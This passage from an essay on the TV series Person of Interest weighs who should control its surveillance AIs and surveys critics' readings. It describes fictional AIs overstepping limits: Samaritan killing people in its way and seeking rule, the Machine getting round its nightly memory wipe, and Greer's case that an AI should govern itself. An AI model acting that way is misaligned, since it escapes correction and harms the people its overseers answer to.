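Garrison lasts longer because he gives way. In the finale, "return 0" (5.13), Samaritan fires a Navy cruise missile at a building in Manhattan. According to TVmaze's *return 0 Recap*, the government explains a week later that a cyber-attack launched the missile by mistake. Greer had promised that Decima would take the blame for any scandal, but at Garrison's committee hearing the chairwoman blames Northern Lights, and nobody mentions Decima.

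### The state, a company, vigilantes or the AI

The best argument for state ownership is that Northern Lights stopped attacks, even if nobody outside the program can check how many. The program also closed once the public learned of it, and no other custodian in the series gives up an AI because of public opinion. The ferry bombing badly damages the state's case, because officials killed members of the public to keep their secret. Garrison's approval of Samaritan weakens it further, because he is so afraid of another attack that he gives the feeds to the man who arranged the last one.

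McCourt argues that a company should have such power because the government can't be trusted with it. Decima seems to support his argument by finding a terrorist within a day, but that same day it uses public surveillance data to kidnap Grace, who has done nothing wrong. Any terms officials might have set in a contract with Decima also become harder to enforce once the company has apparently ceased to exist.

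Finch's team is the most sympathetic candidate. Its members usually watch before they act and don't work for profit, and Finch stops them from doing some terrible things. He refuses to have McCourt killed, and when Root tortures Control for information about Shaw, he makes her stop. But the team is as unaccountable as Northern Lights. It works in secret, using surveillance data it has no legal right to, and in "Death Benefit" it abducts McCourt, an elected official, and debates whether to execute him. If Finch hadn't objected, McCourt could have appealed to nobody else.

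Finch abandons his restraint near the end of the series. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Destruction of Samaritan*, the deaths of Root and Carl Elias, a crime boss who had become an ally, lead him to do whatever is necessary to destroy Samaritan. He releases ICE-9, a computer virus he has taken from a military base, which wrecks financial markets and infrastructure around the world. On the screens in Times Square, Samaritan tells him that it can save humanity and asks whether this is his decision to make. In TVmaze's account, Finch answers that it isn't, but he is making it anyway. He may well be right that Samaritan must be destroyed, but he makes billions of people bear the consequences without asking any of them, and Northern Lights never did anything on that scale.

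Greer thinks that an AI should be in charge of itself and of everyone else. He tells Finch that the era of the nation-state is over and that Samaritan will decide by pure logic. In Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show To Include A.I.* (2014), an interview after the third-season finale, Nolan objects to calling Greer a fascist. Greer lived through the Blitz as a child and worked for MI6 during the Cold War, and Nolan says these experiences led him to conclude that "humans make terrible rulers". The series offers plenty of evidence for this view, including Control and Garrison. But Samaritan can't determine by logic alone whose interests to count, and with the Correction it starts killing people mainly because they are in its way.

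The Machine is a better argument for letting an AI govern itself. It keeps sending warnings after the government can no longer compel it, and in the finale a copy of it destroys the last of Samaritan and resumes its work. Yet it apparently wanted McCourt dead, and Finch tells Greer that he limited it because he feared it might decide humanity was irrelevant. Its good conduct also depends on how Finch made it, since only one of his versions learned to care, according to Person of Interest Wiki. Anyone who wants to let an AI govern itself has to know whether theirs will behave well, and Claypool's Samaritan turned out quite differently from the Machine.

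### What Nolan and Plageman expected

In their January 2014 interview with Gizmodo, Nolan and Plageman describe Greer as a composite of "private data brokers" such as Google, the data-analysis firm Palantir and the traffic app Waze. Nolan's argument is partly about cost. He says Raúl Castro once had to recruit a million people for Cuba's spy network, which only a government could afford, but in 20 years a tiny startup might gather enormous amounts of data. He compares the power of such businesses to that of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, except that nuclear weapons stayed with states. He also expects private intelligence firms to take over work from the CIA and the NSA, as military contractors did from the armed forces. He says that "nobody thinks Google knows less than the NSA" and that people just imagine they trust Google more.

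In the same interview, Plageman says that Greer cares only about information and money. But Greer refuses to sell Samaritan and then asks it for orders, which better fits Nolan's later account of him as a disillusioned Cold War veteran. Samaritan is also less private than the comparison with Google implies, since Decima depends on the government for its original code and its surveillance data.

In May, Nolan spoke to Gizmodo again, this time about AI itself. He said that Larry Page of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook were racing to build it, and he expected something roughly human-like within five to ten years. That summer at Comic-Con, Plageman spoke to Dave Maass, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In Maass's *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb* (2014), Plageman calls AI the next great existential risk after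 the bomb. Unlike with the bomb, he says, states now have competition from "a bunch of billionaires in their 30s" who are buying up AI companies. His example is DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought earlier that year.

In January 2015, Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet* reported that Nolan believed many "black box" startups in Mountain View, California, where Google is based, were secretly working on machine intelligence. These companies worried him because nobody could see into them. Fifteen months earlier, he had used the same phrase for the Machine as a reason to trust it, because a black box kept officials from reading people's mail.

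As of December 2026, companies own the strongest AI models. The three leading developers are Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two did not exist when Nolan and Plageman gave these interviews. But governments have not become as irrelevant as Greer expected. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the US government block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Such powers let a government restrain an AI it doesn't own, but it has to use them openly, which Garrison could hardly have done without admitting that Samaritan existed.

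## How critics and scholars read the story

Most critics agree that the officials in *Person of Interest* behave badly, but they disagree about whether the series therefore argues against government surveillance, because the Machine those officials misuse keeps saving lives. Journalists who reviewed the series during its run mostly read it as a warning about the state. Scholars have been more critical of the series, and several argue that it makes surveillance easier to accept.

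### A warning about state power

In "Most Likely To..." (3.19), Peter Collier tells Finch that the government "has a system that watches us every hour of every day," nearly the same words Finch speaks over the opening titles. Gizmodo, reviewing the episode in April 2014, writes that for Collier these words are about politics and authoritarianism, and that viewers have to remember for a moment that the Machine is "a step backward for democratic freedom." The review also acknowledges that the Machine provides a valuable service.

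In *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine*, a short review in the libertarian magazine Reason, Soave finds countless examples in the series of "the folly of letting government sacrifice liberty for security." Northern Lights supplies plenty of them. But Soave doesn't mention that a private company, Decima, runs Samaritan. This matters to a libertarian reading because some of the worst abuses come after the government has handed Decima its surveillance feeds.

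The warning also took time to develop. According to the A.V. Club's *How Person Of Interest captures the national post-post-9/11 mood*, an essay from around the second season, the point at first seemed to be that the surveillance state "wasn't invasive enough". In those early episodes, Finch complains that the government ignores murders it could prevent. The essay describes the security state as "polluted by corruption and career politics" by the second season.

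The A.V. Club contrasts this with *24*, the Fox thriller that began less than two months after September 11. In *24*, the security agencies meant well and needed only to be free of oversight and nosy reporters. The New Republic's *The TV Shows That Prepared Us for the NSA Scandal* similarly describes surveillance technology as the "sole consolation" in *24* but "enormously threatening" in *Person of Interest*, even though the heroes use it for good.

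The A.V. Club also finds the show regretful where *24* was angry. In a flashback set in 2009, Nathan Ingram is upset about how the government has used the Machine, and Finch reminds him of the choices everyone made "seven years ago." The essay takes this to mean that Americans still live with decisions they made hastily after the attacks, at the urging of people they trusted. It also sees little evidence that the spying makes anyone much safer. The next season weakened that point, since Finch credits the Machine in his testimony with stopping dozens of attacks.

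The science fiction novelist Peter Watts (2015), in *Person of Interest*, finds distrust of government in the Machine's design. He asks what you do when you can't prevent terrorism without a Panopticon (a prison in which a guard can watch every inmate) and can't trust the government with one. Finch's answer is to hobble the Machine so that it points to a danger without describing it. This reading explains the sealed system well, but it accepts part of the government's case by assuming that preventing terrorism requires watching everybody.

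The most sympathetic reading of Control is Albert Shepherd's *The Machine of the Knowledge of Good and Evil*, published in First Things in 2014, when he was a doctoral candidate in divinity. Shepherd calls her "relentlessly brutal" when she tortures Root, but he thinks that after her testimony about the Pentagon on September 11, viewers understand her motives and might have done the same in her place.

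Shepherd condemns the state that Control serves. When Greer proposes that Samaritan should rule, Finch tells him to "beware of false idols", and Shepherd extends the warning to the state. He argues that a government that takes on "semi-divine powers" and demands its citizens' faith has become an idol, and could turn those powers on dissenters or Christians. The comparison suits Garrison, who will trust any AI that promises to warn him of the next attack. It fits the public less well, because the government hides the Machine and so never asks citizens to believe in it. The series also treats faith in an AI more favorably than Shepherd does. Root worships the Machine, and her trust in it mostly proves justified in the later seasons.

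### Henry Peck and Edward Snowden

The series owes much of its reputation for predicting real events to "No Good Deed" (1.22), a May 2012 episode about the NSA analyst Henry Peck. In a January 2014 New Yorker passage quoted in Scheer's *This TV Show Predicted NSA Surveillance*, Joshua Rothman described the morning in June 2013 when the show's writers learned of Edward Snowden. Sixteen months earlier, they had written a young, idealistic analyst who discovers "illegal surveillance on a massive scale", arranges to meet a journalist and has to run from government assassins. Amanda Segel, one of the writers, told Rothman that their show had become "more real."

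Some observers called the premise far-fetched in 2011. In January 2014, Nolan told television reporters that the disclosures about NSA surveillance had "validated our decision to wear tinfoil hats", according to iNFOnews' *‘Person of Interest’ producer says NSA surveillance revelations vindicate show’s premise*.

The writers relied more on research than on guesswork. Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that the leaks were no revelation to careful newspaper readers, since William Binney, an earlier NSA whistleblower, had been saying the same things in public for years. The writers had also gone "again and again" to Shane Harris, who writes about surveillance. Michael Emerson told Maass that Nolan and Plageman gave him a book about a computerized surveillance system that the government built around the turn of the century and then shelved over worries about domestic spying.

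Snowden got reporters to publish his documents, but Peck fails to expose the Machine, and Northern Lights stays secret for almost two more seasons. "There's no one to tell," Reese concludes in the episode. The series was right about the scale of the surveillance but too pessimistic about a whistleblower's chances of being heard. It was more accurate about what would follow. Nolan found the public's response to Snowden "slightly underwhelming", and Plageman thought that convenience had made people less capable of outrage.

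Gizmodo suggests that the series takes place in an alternate timeline where Snowden never leaked anything and Collier has taken his place. The evidence is mixed. The review notes that an old colleague of Finch's mentions leaks early in the third season and dismisses them as a "distraction" from the real programs, and Watts recalls dialogue about "that piece of crap PRISM". The characters seem to know about some version of the disclosures. If so, Northern Lights survived them because everyone was arguing about a lesser program.

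### The case that the series makes surveillance acceptable

*The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction* (Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez, 2016) makes the most detailed case against the series, based on its first four seasons. It draws on the sociologist Frank Furedi, who argues that since September 11, Western societies have stopped asking how probable a disaster is and act if it is merely possible. People who think this way want action before anyone has weighed the evidence, and they come to see themselves as vulnerable and in need of protectors.

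Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez find both suspicion and helplessness in the series. In their reading, anyone may turn out to be dangerous, as the prosecutor Diane Hansen does in the pilot, and in another episode a laid-off family man looks so much like a terrorist that even his wife suspects him. Hardly anyone can cope without Finch's money and Reese's training. Among the people whose numbers come up, the scholars count 16 victims and 7 aggressors in the first season, and 20 victims and 1 aggressor in the third. These figures support their point about helplessness better than their point about suspicion, because nearly everyone counted in the third season is innocent.

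They acknowledge that the series shows corrupt police, torture, illegal detention and a government that pays for security with drug money. But they call this "very timid hints at a critique", partly because the heroes never consider activism or political action, and instead rescue people one at a time and leave the system as it was.

This is mostly right. Finch does try to talk Congressman McCourt out of giving Decima the feeds, but only while holding him captive. Ingram and Peck both try to go to the press, and the government kills Ingram and hunts Peck. A defender could say the series shows why ordinary politics fails against a secret program. The two scholars would probably reply that this is what troubles them, since a story that blocks every lawful remedy encourages viewers to think resistance is pointless.

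Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez infer this effect on viewers from plots and dialogue, without asking any viewers. The little evidence from people who know the series well is mixed. Amy Acker told Maass that she now hesitates when her phone asks for her location. Sarah Shahi said the show had made her more aware of being watched, which she called a total violation of privacy but also "fine" in a way, because she had nothing to hide.

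Their argument about Vigilance is stronger. The only organized opposition to surveillance in the story is violent and, because Greer created it, unknowingly serves a company that profits from surveillance. This doesn't clear the government, since Collier's files were genuine and he had good reason to be angry about his brother's arrest. In October 2013, Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that the writers were exploring a public backlash, and that this might be wishful thinking after the muted reaction to Snowden. By the end of that season, Vigilance, the show's version of that backlash, had taken jurors hostage and shot a presidential aide.

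In *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance* (2023), Grondin and Hogue object more to the series' portrayal of AI than to its plot. They argue in the abstract that the series adds to the hype of big data as a cure-all and makes surveillance seem banal. They think it could have supported a full analysis of the politics of algorithmic surveillance, but fails because it is uncritical about how AI detects threats.

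Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 300 million are planning attacks, and that a system flags 99 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 990 plotters and almost three million innocent people. The Machine somehow avoids this problem. Its numbers nearly always lead to a real crime, and when something goes wrong, it is usually because people have misread a number or lied about it. Samaritan is only a partial exception, since the danger comes mainly from its goals and much less from mistaking harmless people for terrorists.

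The way the series is filmed may also help make surveillance feel ordinary. Viewers see much of the series through the Machine's cameras and rely on that footage to follow the story. The abstract of *Serial Surveillance*, a Film Quarterly article on television from *24* to *Westworld*, makes the related point that surveillance in these shows is both a storytelling device and a way of imagining the American security state.

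Grondin had been kinder to the series in *Publicizing the US National Security State through Entertainment* (2014), writing that its dystopia could be the basis for a critique of a state "blatantly violating the privacy of American citizens." The two judgments are compatible, since a series can criticize officials while going easy on their software. But the 2014 judgment came a year after Snowden's disclosures, when the state's spying was the obvious subject, and by 2023 AI had become at least as pressing.

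Three recent retrospectives also put AI first, and none mentions the government in its headline. Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) opens by describing the series as a tutorial on artificial intelligence for more than ten million CBS viewers. Motamayor's *15 Years Ago Today* (2026) marks the fifteenth anniversary by celebrating the series as one of the best science fiction shows of its decade. In *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*, Wicho (2026) thinks its moral questions have become more relevant since it began.

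*Terror TV and Person of Interest*, a short note on MediaCommons, a site for media scholars, argues that the last season makes an automated security system look benevolent by turning the Machine into a sympathetic woman, so that viewers can feel sad about its work without objecting to it. The writer had earlier found the show's picture of surveillance "anything but sanguine". The fifth season opens with glitches in the title sequence, while Samaritan reclassifies the heroes from assets to threats. By the last two episodes, the Machine appears in Root's form, played by Acker, and talks about its moral education and the nobility of sacrifice.

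This is a fair criticism of the ending, in which the surviving AI goes back to watching everyone and answers to nobody. But it isn't an endorsement of government ownership, because the government lost the Machine three seasons earlier.

The same note begins with half a sentence from Fabrizio Cilento's *The Aesthetics of the Procedural in Post-911 Cinema* (2016), also on MediaCommons. Cilento observes that films about the war on terror put process above any goal or ideal of justice. In the omitted half, he adds that such stories can undermine this attitude by immersing the audience in its extreme consequences. He is writing about films like *Zero Dark Thirty*, but "Relevance" (2.16) does something similar. Viewers admire how efficiently Shaw and Cole work, then learn that the same routine killed Daniel Aquino.

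### Nolan's reply

Nolan had already heard a version of this charge in 2013. He told Smithsonian magazine that he had occasionally read that the show was "kind of an apologia for PRISM", just as some commentators had seen *The Dark Knight*, which he co-wrote, as a defense of George W. Bush. He called such ideas ridiculous and said that the series was good at "posing questions, not supplying answers."

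That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks he set out to defend the NSA, since few defenders of the security state would write a story in which its agents blow up a ferry to silence one man. Plageman said in the same interview that they wanted to show people why they should care about privacy.

But the scholars mainly criticize what the series assumes, and here Nolan concedes a good deal. He says it takes for granted that the Machine exists, along with the "potentially controversial" idea that such a device could be good in the right hands. He also says that the surveillance state is "a given" and cannot be undone. So the series does assume some answers. It explores who should control the Machine and what they should do with its information, but seldom whether anyone could do without it. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez object to this sense of inevitability.

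Nolan's fears about real surveillance also support the critics. He suggested that storage might be the most serious issue. People might trust President Obama with their emails from 2013, he said, but a president three administrations later could still have them, in a very different political climate. Finch designed the Machine to erase its memory every night, but in the second season it finds a way around this. In the final episodes it looks back over its past, and its memories help make it sympathetic. Viewers come to love an AI that watches everyone and remembers, which is close to what worried Nolan. His reply therefore defends the series' treatment of officials fairly well, but is much less convincing about its treatment of the technology.

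### Complaints about realism

Gizmodo calls the idea that government surveillance is highly effective a fantasy, one that "does not appear to have been true in real life." This is more damaging than an ordinary complaint about plausibility, because Control's whole defense rests on results. The series shows that secret killings would be hard to justify even if the surveillance worked, but a viewer who finds Control persuasive might easily forget that the show is not evidence that the NSA's surveillance did work.

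The same review also calls the organized underground that breaks into the FBI to steal documents a fantasy. Snowden needed no underground or break-in, because the NSA's security was so poor that a contractor could copy files from his desk. Maass, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was glad that the "silly 'privacy terrorist' story arc" had ended, though he thought the series overall explained his field well to a popular audience. Gizmodo defends the plot as good science fiction. Its reviewer thought that an armed movement against surveillance might exist one day, and that it was smart to imagine a world that already had one.

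It is still odd that the series gives so little attention to people like Maass, whose organization fights surveillance in court and through public campaigns. The closest it comes is the surveillance case before the Supreme Court in "YHWH" (4.22), which matters to the plot only because Control thinks someone is about to bomb the building.
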